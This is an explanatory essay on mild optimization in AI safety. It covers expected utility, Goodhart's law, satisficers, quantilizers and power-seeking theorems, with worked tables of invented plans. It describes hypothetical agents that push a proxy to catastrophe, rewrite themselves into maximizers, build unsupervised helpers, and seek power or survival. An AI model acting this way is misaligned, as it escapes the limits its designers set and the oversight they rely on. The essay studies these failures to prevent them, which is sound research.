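# Mild optimization outside the expected utility framework

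## What is mild optimization, and what counts as leaving expected utility?

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for or carrying out extreme ways to score higher on it. The usual example, from AI safety, is a request to paint one car pink. A mild agent finds some paint, paints the car and stops. An agent that optimizes without restraint may keep adding coats, checking its work or guarding the car against repainting, because each of these makes it slightly more likely that a pink car exists. *Mild optimization*, an entry on LessWrong, a community website about reasoning and AI, contrasts the mild agent with one trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. The idea is also called "soft optimization" and has about a dozen less common names.

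The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016) describes a larger version of the request in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, an essay on the website Arbital. The AI should paint all cars pink without turning everything within its future reach into pink-painted cars, and without painting everything in sight in case it misses something that might be a car. Most people know at once what would count as too much for either request. Turning that knowledge into a rule for choosing is harder, partly because the standard rule in the theory of rational choice favors actions they would consider excessive.

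### Expected utility and the maximizer

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the simplest model of optimization as "arg max": take a space of options and a function that gives each option a score, then pick an option with the highest score. An agent that always does this is a maximizer. When the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, the standard score is expected utility. The agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the probability that the action produces that outcome, and adds up the products. For an action a and outcomes o,

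EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o).

Suppose the utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A plan's expected utility is then its probability of success. A maximizer will choose a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success over one with a 0.999 probability, no matter how much more paint, labour or electricity the first plan uses, because the utility function does not count those things.

The main argument for this rule goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 derived it from conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any list of outcomes with their probabilities. In plain words, the four conditions, or axioms, are these:

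- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. Either it prefers one of them or it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N. Its preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: given a good, a middling and a bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one. No outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse every chance of it, however tiny.
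- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it still does after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. As Levine (2026) states the theorem in *Math for AI safety*, the function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

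Philosophers dispute some of the axioms more than others. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little to trade around the circle and end up holding what it started with. Levine adds that competition may weed out agents that can be exploited in this way, so that the survivors look like maximizers even if nobody designed them to be. The case for completeness is weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and many philosophers think rationality does not require a verdict in every such case.

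Expected utility maximization is also compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out. It is an assumption about how an agent picks means to its ends. A maximizer would therefore behave mildly if its ranking put "one pink car, little effort, nothing else disturbed" at the top. The danger comes from combining full maximization with a ranking that the designers got somewhat wrong.

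### Why strong pursuit of a proxy score goes wrong

Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so the agent pursues a proxy score, a stated measure that may differ from what they had in mind. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a maximizer that must make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. The crash is a hidden cost, meaning harm that the proxy score leaves out.

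The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The severity of Goodhart's law depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, modelled a proxy as the true goal plus an error, and asked how well the two still correlate among the top-scoring options. With normally distributed errors, the correlation fades, but extremely slowly. When very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, picking high scorers increasingly means picking options with large errors. They call the effect weak Goodhart when further optimization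 becomes useless for the true goal, and strong Goodhart when the correlation turns negative and further optimization does harm.

They also offer a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when large errors are common. If proxy and goal correlate at 0.9, choosing from anything narrower than about the top 49% of options may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few real measures come close to. The guide assumes that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped this assumption and found that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when extreme values of both goal and error are rare. When extreme errors are common but extreme values of the goal are rare, they found a case where overoptimization still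 occurs.

The table lists five invented plans for a single job, few enough to check by hand. The base probability is how often a human doing the job would choose each plan, so the column is a base distribution, a reference for ordinary behaviour. The agent sees the proxy score but not the hidden cost, which is in the same units as the score.

| Plan | Base probability | Proxy score | Hidden cost |
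|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 7 | 1 |
| D | 0.04 | 8 | 2 |
| E | 0.01 | 10 | 100 |

An agent that imitates the base distribution gets an average proxy score of 0.50×2 + 0.30×5 + 0.15×7 + 0.04×8 + 0.01×10 = 3.97. Its average hidden cost is 0.15×1 + 0.04×2 + 0.01×100 = 1.23, which leaves a net value of 2.74. A maximizer always picks plan E, for a score of 10, a hidden cost of 100 and a net value of −90. You could hardly predict this from the scores, since moving from D to E adds only 2 to the score but 98 to the hidden cost. Even for the imitator, 1.00 of the 1.23 in expected hidden cost comes from its 1% chance of picking E.

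The disaster in the table's last row is invented, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives reasons to expect something like it in complex environments. The paper contrasts two humanoid robots. One runs an untrained neural network and probably just falls over, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximizes an arbitrary reward function, so it would rearrange the world to suit that function. Under the paper's conditions, maximizing a fixed objective over outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes. The argument assumes that a world optimized for an arbitrary objective is worth far less to the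 designers than the current one, which seems plausible when human preferences are complicated.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance how far a proxy can be optimized before it breaks down. Knowing this would require a mathematical description of the true goal, and designers use proxies because they don't have one. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, for instance by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin. Their argument supports having some limit more strongly than it supports any particular limit.

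### Low impact and small goals

People easily confuse mildness with low impact. A low-impact agent tries to change little in the world beyond its task, but it could still optimize fanatically for that. An agent told to paint a car pink could paint it and then work as hard as it can to eliminate every other effect of its activity. If the measure of impact contains a subtle flaw, an agent optimizing that hard is likely to find it, which is why LessWrong treats mildness as a complement to low impact. Mildness does not guarantee low impact either, because an easy, barely optimized plan might happen to fill galaxies with pink cars.

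The other neighbouring idea is a small goal, one that an agent can satisfy in a limited region, by a set time and with limited effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* shows how a goal that looks small can fail to limit effort even when utility is capped, using the scene from Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice" in which Mickey Mouse commands a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. The broomstick can never be entirely certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras might be faulty or its memory corrupt. Another bucket of water always makes success slightly more probable, so a maximizer of expected utility keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

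LessWrong therefore recommends asking for all three properties together. An agent with a small, clearly achievable goal, a penalty on side effects and no drive to make tiny further improvements seems much more likely to paint the car and stop than an agent with only one of them.

### Three ways to leave the framework

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected utility theory into three components: a utility function over consequences, a probability function over events, and a norm that ranks acts by combining the two into an expectation. Rival theories generally replace or extend one of these. Mild optimization needs a slightly different division, because a designer can also keep the ranking and build an agent that need not choose the top-ranked act.

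The most direct way to leave expected utility maximization is to change the choice rule, so that the agent still scores its options but need not take the highest-scoring one. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set threshold. A quantilizer, which MIRI calls "a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer", draws at random from the top-scoring fraction of a base distribution. This departs from maximizing the score, since a maximizer has reason to randomize only between options that tie. Arbital's *Other-izing* criticizes maximizers, satisficers and "meliorizers", which replace their current policy only with one that scores higher, and poses the search for a better choice rule as an open problem. Part of the motive is practical, because no agent with limited computing power can work out the expected utility of every possible action. The ideal rule would also let designers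 adjust how strongly the agent optimizes. Limiting how many plans an agent examines is harder to classify, because the agent may still take the best plan it finds. In that case it has fewer options but the same choice rule.

A designer can instead change how the agent evaluates uncertain or multiple results. People seem to do this themselves. In a version of a problem from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a 66% chance of $2,400 has been replaced with nothing in both options. Under the independence axiom, a change common to both options shouldn't affect which one a person prefers, so no utility function can represent both preferences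 as maximizing expected utility. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that utility functions also cause problems when an agent has to pursue several independent objectives that do not reduce to one another.

Changing how an agent evaluates plans does not by itself make it mild. An agent that always picks the plan with the best worst-case result has left expected utility, but it still maximizes a score. Other changes sound like departures from expected utility but only alter the shape of the utility function, and the agent still maximizes its expected value. For example, the research group Forethought has proposed AIs that avoid risk because each further unit of what they want adds less utility than the last, and its researchers note that this is compatible with expected utility maximization.

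The remaining way out is to change the goal from a quantity to a set or a condition, such as a room between 19 and 21 degrees or a total within an acceptable range. An agent with such a goal has nothing further to gain once the condition holds, but it leaves the expected utility framework only if it does not convert the goal back into a probability of success and keep pushing that probability higher. The cauldron's goal was also a condition, and the flood came from rewriting it as a utility of 1 or 0 and then maximizing the expected value.

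### Order and numbers

An agent can give up maximizing and still depend on a utility-like ranking, meaning a complete and transitive ordering of options that its design must use, whether or not it picks the top one. A quantilizer needs such a ranking to find the top fraction of options. The imitator in the table of five plans doesn't need one, because it copies the base probabilities and ignores the scores.

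An ordinal ranking gives only the order of the options, which for the five plans by proxy score is E, D, C, B, A. Changing the scores from 2, 5, 7, 8 and 10 to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would preserve that order, and a maximizer choosing among the plans would still take E. Cardinal numbers also carry information about the distances between options, which averages depend on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two even gambles, one between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, the other between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers express only order, the 5 can be replaced with a 10, which raises the second gamble's average to 5 and makes it look better than the first.

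Von Neumann and Morgenstern used preferences over lotteries to measure distances between outcomes on a utility scale. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The imitator's average score of 3.97 is meaningful only if the proxy scores are cardinal in this way, and the net value of 2.74 also requires scores and hidden costs to share a unit. A rule that uses only which of two plans ranks higher needs neither assumption. But any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list can be written as ordinal utilities, so describing a design without numbers does not show that it lacks a utility function.

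## Does aiming for "good enough" keep an agent mild?

The best-known alternative to maximizing is to accept an option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon proposed this in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) as a description of how people choose. Economic theory assumed that people know their options and can calculate which one ranks highest on a stable scale of preferences. Simon saw no evidence that anyone makes such calculations when a choice is at all complex, and he set out to describe a kind of rationality that real organisms have the information and computing power to carry out.

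### Simon's aspiration level

Simon's main simplification was to give every outcome one of two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. In one of his examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything above it as satisfactory. This scale doesn't capture the seller's preference for $25,000 over $16,000. Simon answered that offers often come one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Also, if additional money matters less and less to the seller, the two-valued scale may be a reasonable approximation of a finer one.

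The agent finds a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action that can lead only to outcomes in that set. Chess players similarly look for a move that leads to a clearly won position however the opponent replies, without worrying whether another move would also win. Simon tried this procedure on two middle-game positions. A sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10²⁴ variations, but his procedure required examining fewer than 100 lines of play.

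Herbert Simon's 1956 paper, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment", used a maze to model an organism with several needs. In his memoir, *Models of my life*, Simon recalls that this organism could meet all its needs at a satisfactory level without "superhuman powers of intelligence and computation". He named this behaviour satisficing in the same paper.

Neither paper was about safety. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than 60 years of later research and found that how well satisficing works depends on the situation. It typically does worse than optimizing when an agent knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, but it can do better than more complex strategies when nobody can determine the best action. These findings support satisficing as a competent way to choose, but they leave open whether it is also a restrained one.

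Simon's own account gives some reason to doubt that aiming for "good enough" keeps an agent mild. He thought that a person's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Over time, this tends to leave little more than one satisfactory option. A very capable agent would find satisfactory options easily, so the same process could push its threshold up towards the best result it can get. A designer who wants mildness would probably have to keep the threshold fixed.

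Maximization can also produce a threshold. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for a house seller who knows the probabilities of future offers. Each day, this price equals the expected sale price if the seller refuses that day's offers and sets the best acceptance prices from then on. This seller accepts the highest offer above a threshold, as a satisficer might, but the thresholds maximize the expected sale price. Simon thought that ordinary sellers lack the information for this calculation, so they start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

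### Where the threshold goes

A threshold has different effects depending on what the agent compares with it. Suppose the agent applies it to outcomes. If U is the original utility and u is the threshold, this means replacing U with a new utility V, which is 1 when U is at least u and 0 otherwise. The expected value of V is the probability of reaching the threshold:

E[V] = P(U ≥ u).

An agent that maximizes E[V] is equivalent to the pink-car maximizer from the first section, and it still works to raise E[V] from 0.999 to 0.9999. According to LessWrong, such an agent has a reason to use up all the energy in the universe if each extra unit always improves its prospects slightly.

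The agent can instead apply the threshold to expected utility. In LessWrong's example, an agent with the same utility of 1 or 0 may carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. The agent can now settle for a policy with a 0.96 chance of success. But it may also choose one with a 0.99999999 chance, whatever that policy does to the rest of the world, so the threshold allows the agent to be mild but doesn't ensure it.

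Simon's procedure is stricter than either version, because every possible outcome of an action has to be satisfactory, however unlikely. A broomstick that can never rule out a faulty camera might find no action that qualifies. Simon expected an organism in that position to lower its aspiration level or look for more options, and thought more persistent organisms would rely more on the search. For a powerful agent, searching more widely would be more worrying than lowering its aspiration level.

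Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes the appeal of a threshold on expected utility. An agent that values paperclips and has a target of 9 is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, so it has no need to make more or to keep counting the ones it has. A comment under the essay points out that a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips also meets the target, because its expected yield is ten, even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. An agent that values at most nine paperclips in any outcome, and then takes the average, would value the gamble at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and reject it, but it would have a reason to keep counting its paperclips.

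### Which acceptable plan?

A satisficer with a threshold of 5 chooses among the five plans from the first section, treating each plan's proxy score as its expected utility. Plan A fails with a score of 2. Plans B, C, D and E all pass, and the threshold does not distinguish the harmless B from the disastrous E. The result depends on how the agent breaks the tie.

| How the agent chooses among B, C, D and E | Average score | Average hidden cost | Net value |
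|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the lowest score that passes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Draws in proportion to the base probabilities | 5.94 | 2.46 | 3.48 |
| Draws evenly at random | 7.5 | 25.75 | −18.25 |
| Takes the highest score | 10 | 100 | −90 |

All four agents are satisficers with the same threshold, and the last of them behaves exactly like a maximizer. Changing the threshold doesn't help much. A threshold of 6 rules out plan B, and a threshold of 9 rules out every plan except E. A minimum score can exclude only low-scoring plans, which in this table are the safer ones. To exclude E, a designer would also need an upper limit, as in a goal stated as an acceptable range.

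Simon acknowledged that his procedure does not guarantee a unique choice. He suggested that people examine options in sequence and take the first satisfactory one. When someone sells a house, the order depends on when buyers make their offers. In chess it depends on how the player thinks, and Simon knew of no theory that could predict it. The same would be true of an AI that generates its own plans. If its planning method produces extreme plans first, taking the first satisfactory plan does not protect against them. Satisficing also affects which plans the agent ever considers, because the agent stops searching once it finds a satisfactory one.

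An agent that may randomize has even more acceptable options. Arbital's *Other-izing* describes a policy X with an expected utility of 0.98 and a threshold of 0.95. The agent could sometimes switch from X to a policy worth 0 and still meet the threshold. With these numbers, it could do so about 3% of the time. In the table of five plans, a lottery with a 5/8 chance of A and a 3/8 chance of E has an average score of exactly 5, so it passes despite a net value of −32.5. A threshold can therefore permit needless waste as well as needless effort, and Arbital suggests that people would be disturbed to see an otherwise aligned AI behave this way.

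### How a satisficer can become a maximizer

An agent that can rewrite its own code has another acceptable option, which is to stop being a satisficer. Armstrong's argument starts from an inequality between two expected utilities:

E(U, if some agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if some agent satisfices U).

A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes settles for less. A satisficer that has found a strategy for reaching its threshold could also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the strategy to its new self. This is easier if the strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple. Armstrong concludes that designers should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless the design includes very well programmed rules against this move. He allows an exception when other agents would punish the satisficer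 for becoming a maximizer.

The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the satisficer, which is weaker than the claim in the essay's title. Showing that the satisficer would choose this over its other acceptable options requires a further assumption, such as a preference for whatever is easiest. Several commenters similarly asked why an agent already above its threshold would bother to change. One reply was that the agent may not be above its threshold yet, and that an agent permanently content with its situation would never do anything.

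Another commenter suggested making the agent care about staying above the threshold in future, which might make it avoid risky changes to itself. The reply was that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because without new information its expected utility could never fall.

A commenter called BruceyB came up with a case in which a satisficer has to change. Sally, whose target is 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, because they meet her target. Before the toss, her expected number of paperclips is therefore

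½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is below the target. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and take the 10, for an expected

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Becoming a maximizer meets Sally's target and remaining a satisficer does not, so she rewrites herself.

The example depends on Sally deciding one step at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she would choose "turn down the first offer", as a maximizer would, and would not need to rewrite anything. Armstrong added this to the essay, and suggested that an agent which chooses whole strategies but has limited computing power might become a maximizer in case it can't work out all the right strategies in advance. The example also depends on a demanding target. With a target of 8.5, Sally could stay as she is, although nothing in her decision rule would stop her from changing. Another commenter noted that when several strategies meet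 the target, the agent's original tie-breaking rule still applies.

A satisficer that cannot modify itself could still build a maximizer to reach its target. Commenters pointed out that creating a helper to gather resources is often a simple way to reach a target, and that the helper may continue unsupervised after the target is met.

### Can the threshold go inside the utility function?

One commenter objected that Armstrong's conclusion follows from how he built the agent, Sally. Her utility function rewards every additional paperclip, and her contentment at 9 is a separate rule. The commenter compared her to an honest man who wants as much money as possible and is subject to the law, but can suspend it whenever he likes. An agent like this will treat its threshold as an obstacle. The commenter suggested putting the threshold inside the utility function, so that utility rises with the expected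 number of paperclips up to 9 and then stays at 9. Sally would then value 9 and 10 paperclips equally and would gain nothing by becoming a maximizer.

Armstrong replied that this is "just a utility maximiser with a bounded utility function". The two eventually agreed that they had been using the word "satisficer" differently. Satisficers with an external threshold tend to become maximizers, while those with an internal threshold are maximizers from the start.

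This argument holds for an agent that caps the value of each outcome and then maximizes the average, since it will always prefer a little more certainty. The commenter's formula instead caps the expected number of paperclips. An agent using it would be indifferent between all plans with an expected yield of nine or more, so it would have no reason to push for certainty. It would also have no reason to prefer a modest plan to an extreme one, so the tie-breaking problem returns. The commenter also proposed a utility of 1 when the expected number is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. This agent would have a reason not to become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot the range.

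Armstrong replied that an agent with two targets could still become a maximizer, even if maximizing one quantity would ruin its chances of getting enough of the other, because the targets can be combined into one. If the agent needs U₁ to exceed N₁ and U₂ to exceed N₂, it can define a new utility as the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂, and require its expected value to be positive. (This is somewhat stricter than requiring each target to be met on average.) The agent could then maximize this new utility. The commenter thought this would at least be a less dangerous maximizer, since an agent with hundreds of targets would find it harder to neglect something people value. Whether it would be less dangerous depends on how closely the things left out of the targets are connected to the things included.

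### Reflective stability

Researchers describe Sally's problem in terms of reflective consistency and reflective stability. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of building another agent that decides as it does. It is reflectively stable if it builds or becomes only such agents. Arbital's *Reflective stability* gives the satisficer as an example of the difference. A satisficer is consistent because it will approve of building another satisficer that it expects to reach the threshold, but it is not stable because it may also approve of building a maximizer.

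Stability matters for mild optimization because the designers' safety analysis applies to the agent they built, and may no longer apply once that agent modifies itself. But stability is not good in itself, since an agent that values only paperclips also has stable values if any successor it builds will value only paperclips.

According to LessWrong, the problem is broader than an agent rewriting itself completely. At many points in its reasoning, an agent could take the highest-ranked solution as easily as a random good one. Each of these choices could introduce some maximizing, and the satisficing rule gives the agent no reason to avoid it. Even a person who dislikes effort might build a powerful AI to do a job if that seemed like less work than doing the job themselves. Satisficing seems safe from this only when the agent runs entirely on fixed, simple procedures and builds nothing more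 complicated than a pocket calculator.

Yudkowsky calls the missing alternative an "other-izer". A meliorizer, which switches only to options it considers better, does not qualify because it shares the satisficer's weakness. It can approve of building another meliorizer, but becoming a maximizer might raise its expected utility. According to Arbital, an other-izer must be usable with limited computing power and at least reflectively consistent, preferably reflectively stable. On LessWrong's account, mild optimization would also limit the effort of any agent the AI builds. Handing the job to a second AI that optimizes hard should not count as a mild solution, even if it takes the first AI little effort. Quantilizers are a partial answer because they are not equally willing to become maximizers.

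### Satisficers and power

Many AI safety researchers expect capable agents to seek power, meaning to stay active and keep their options open, because this is useful for most goals. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that this tendency requires only that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choices. The agent does not have to be a maximizer, so a satisficer may seek power too.

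Their theorem concerns a decision rule that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probability that the agent chooses an outcome from a given set. Let A and B be two such sets, with B usually the larger. Shuffling a utility function means keeping the same numbers but assigning them to different outcomes. Suppose each version of the utility function that makes the agent favour A can be matched with n shuffled versions that make it favour B, and no shuffled version is matched twice. Counting the matches then proves that, among all the versions, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

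Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man game that has three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he reaches a cherry, or he reaches an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. A maximizer survives in four cases and chooses death in the two where death is worth 10. Now take a satisficer with a threshold of 3 that chooses evenly among the acceptable endings. In the two cases where death is worth 0, only the fruits are acceptable and the agent always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit are both acceptable, so it survives half the time. Over all six cases, its average chance of survival is

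(2 × 1 + 4 × ½) / 6 = 2/3.

The maximizer's average is also 2/3, as is the average for an agent that ignores utilities and picks an ending at random. Agents tend to survive because two of the three endings involve survival, so aiming lower doesn't reduce this tendency.

The general result covers any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options. This includes the satisficer that chooses evenly at random, an agent that minimizes utility, an agent that takes the best of several random draws, and a quantilizer whose base distribution treats all options alike. The result applies when B contains n copies of A, meaning that swapping outcomes can turn A into n different parts of B without changing the full set of options.

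The theorem counts possible goals without weighting them by how likely designers are to choose each one. A careful designer might pick one of the few utility functions that do not favour power. Turner and Tadepalli state that they have not proved that people will build AI that seeks power over the world. Their results do not apply to agents whose decisions are not retargetable, and seem less worrying when changing the goal can redirect only the agent's immediate actions and not the final outcome. They also did not yet see how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

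The assumption about ties also matters for satisficers. An agent that breaks ties in favour of the least disruptive plan uses information other than expected utilities, so the general result does not automatically cover it. In the example of the five plans, the safety also came from the tie-breaking rule.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will be easier to retarget. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the early algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for collecting items can't get it out. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far more of the game and can probably pursue a much wider range of goals. If this pattern is general, weak satisficers may appear safe mainly because of their limited abilities.

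### A satisficer that learns from experience

The satisficers discussed so far know the expected utility of each option. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analysed one that has to learn it. Their agent faces a multi-armed bandit, which is like a row of slot machines, or "arms", that each pay 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. The agent gives each arm i a value

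Iᵢ = ρᵢ × (r̄ᵢ − S),

where ρᵢ is the arm's share of all trials so far, r̄ᵢ is its average reward and S is the aspiration level. The agent then picks the arm with the highest value. They call the rule risk-sensitive satisficing.

Suppose the agent has used arm 1 for 80% of its trials, with an average reward of 0.7, and arm 2 for the other 20%, with an average of 0.9. If the aspiration level S is 0.6, arm 1 has a value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and arm 2 has a value of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the agent stays with arm 1 even though arm 2 has the higher average reward. If S is 1, the values are −0.24 and −0.02, and the agent switches to arm 2, which it has tried less. The agent is therefore conservative when an arm meets its aspirations and exploratory when none does. Some animals forage in a similar way, preferring variable food sources when their expected intake is too low. The rule still picks the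 arm with the highest value, so its mildness comes from how it calculates those values.

Adding S to every value changes none of the choices and turns each value into an estimate of the arm's reward:

qᵢ = (1 − ρᵢ) × S + ρᵢ × r̄ᵢ.

The agent's estimate for each arm is a weighted average of the aspiration level and its experience with that arm. The aspiration level acts like a prior belief about every arm, and it has more weight when the agent has tried an arm less. In one experiment, Shinriki and colleagues set the aspiration level S to 0.6 and used two arms with reward probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Over ten simulations, the agent alternated between the arms for 100 steps and then chose freely. It abandoned the worse arm, and its estimate for that arm drifted back to 0.6 even though it had kept all the data. The researchers call this pseudo-forgetting.

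The other experiment tested what happens when the aspiration level, S, is too high. It used eight arms with reward probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1. It measured regret, the total difference between the expected reward of the best arm and that of the arms the agent chose, averaged over 1,000 simulations. With S halfway between the two best arms, the rule had lower regret than SAT-UCB⁺, an earlier satisficing method. With S at 1.0, regret grew linearly because no arm could meet the target, so the agent never settled. A version that lowers S in response to evidence avoided most of this regret and again did better than SAT-UCB⁺.

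These results are better evidence of competence than of restraint. A mild agent that settled for an acceptable arm would accumulate regret as long as it kept using that arm, so measuring performance by regret favors agents that behave like maximizers. When S lies between the values of the two best arms, only the best arm is satisfactory, and satisficing is the same as optimizing. The task also has no hidden downsides. The rewards were always 1 or 0 with fixed probabilities, and the aspiration level came from outside the model.

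Unlike the adjustment Simon described, this one never raises the aspiration level above its starting point, so success would not make the agent more ambitious. But while no arm meets the original target, the adjusted level also stays above the best average reward so far, so the agent counts no arm as satisfactory. It settles on an arm mainly because the lower target makes it favour the one that looks best.

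## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

In the last section, the satisficer that drew among acceptable plans in proportion to their base probabilities did fairly well, because people rarely choose plan E and so it rarely did either. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI introduced in a 2015 paper, builds on this idea. MIRI describes it as a formal version of satisficing. Unlike a satisficer, it has a proven limit on its expected hidden cost, however badly the designers wrote the score. But the limit is a multiple of the expected hidden cost of ordinary behaviour, as given by the base distribution, so it is reassuring only if that cost is low.

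### The rule

A quantilizer needs a base distribution over actions, an ordering of those actions and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It chooses in three steps:

1. List the actions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down the list, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
3. Draw one of the counted actions at random, in proportion to the probability counted for each.

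With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only among actions with nonzero base probability. A designer with a good model of human behaviour could approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.1 by drawing 1,000 plans from the model, scoring them and picking one of the best 100 at random. A tiny q requires much more computation, since finding a single plan in the top one-billionth takes about a billion draws.

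For the five plans, the top half of the base distribution consists of E, D, C and B, whose base probabilities add up to 0.50. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 doubles each of them, so it picks E with probability 0.02, D with 0.08, C with 0.30 and B with 0.60. The satisficer that drew in proportion to the base probabilities had the same odds, so it also had the same average score (5.94) and hidden cost (2.46). With q = 0.1, the top tenth contains all of E's and D's base probability but only a third of C's, so the quantilizer picks E with probability 0.1, D with 0.4 and C with 0.5.

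| q | Average score | Average hidden cost | Limit on hidden cost (1.23/q) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 3.97 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 2.74 |
| 0.5 | 5.94 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 3.48 |
| 0.2 | 7.35 | 6.15 | 6.15 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 11.3 | 12.3 | −3.6 |
| 0.01 (always E) | 10 | 100 | 123 | −90 |

Mild quantilizing beats imitation in this example, but setting q below about 0.34 does worse than imitation. The guarantee therefore doesn't make every quantilizer safe. It limits the hidden cost to a multiple of the cost of ordinary behaviour, and at q = 0.1 that multiple is ten.

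### Why the cost limit holds

Let b(a) be the base probability of action a, and p(a) the probability that the agent takes it. The density ratio is p(a)/b(a). The designers don't know the hidden cost c(a) of any action, except that it is never negative. They want the agent's expected hidden cost to be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the costs turn out to be:

Σ p(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(a) × c(a), for every possible c.

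This requirement forces every density ratio to be at most 1/q. Suppose an agent took plan E with probability p(E), more than 1/q times its base probability b(E). If E has a cost of 1 and every other plan has a cost of 0, the agent's expected cost is p(E) and the base distribution's is b(E), so the agent exceeds the limit. The same argument applies to every other plan, so the agent can never take a plan whose base probability is zero.

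Conversely, if p(a) is at most b(a)/q for every action, multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the original requirement. Limiting the worst-case cost is therefore equivalent to limiting the density ratio.

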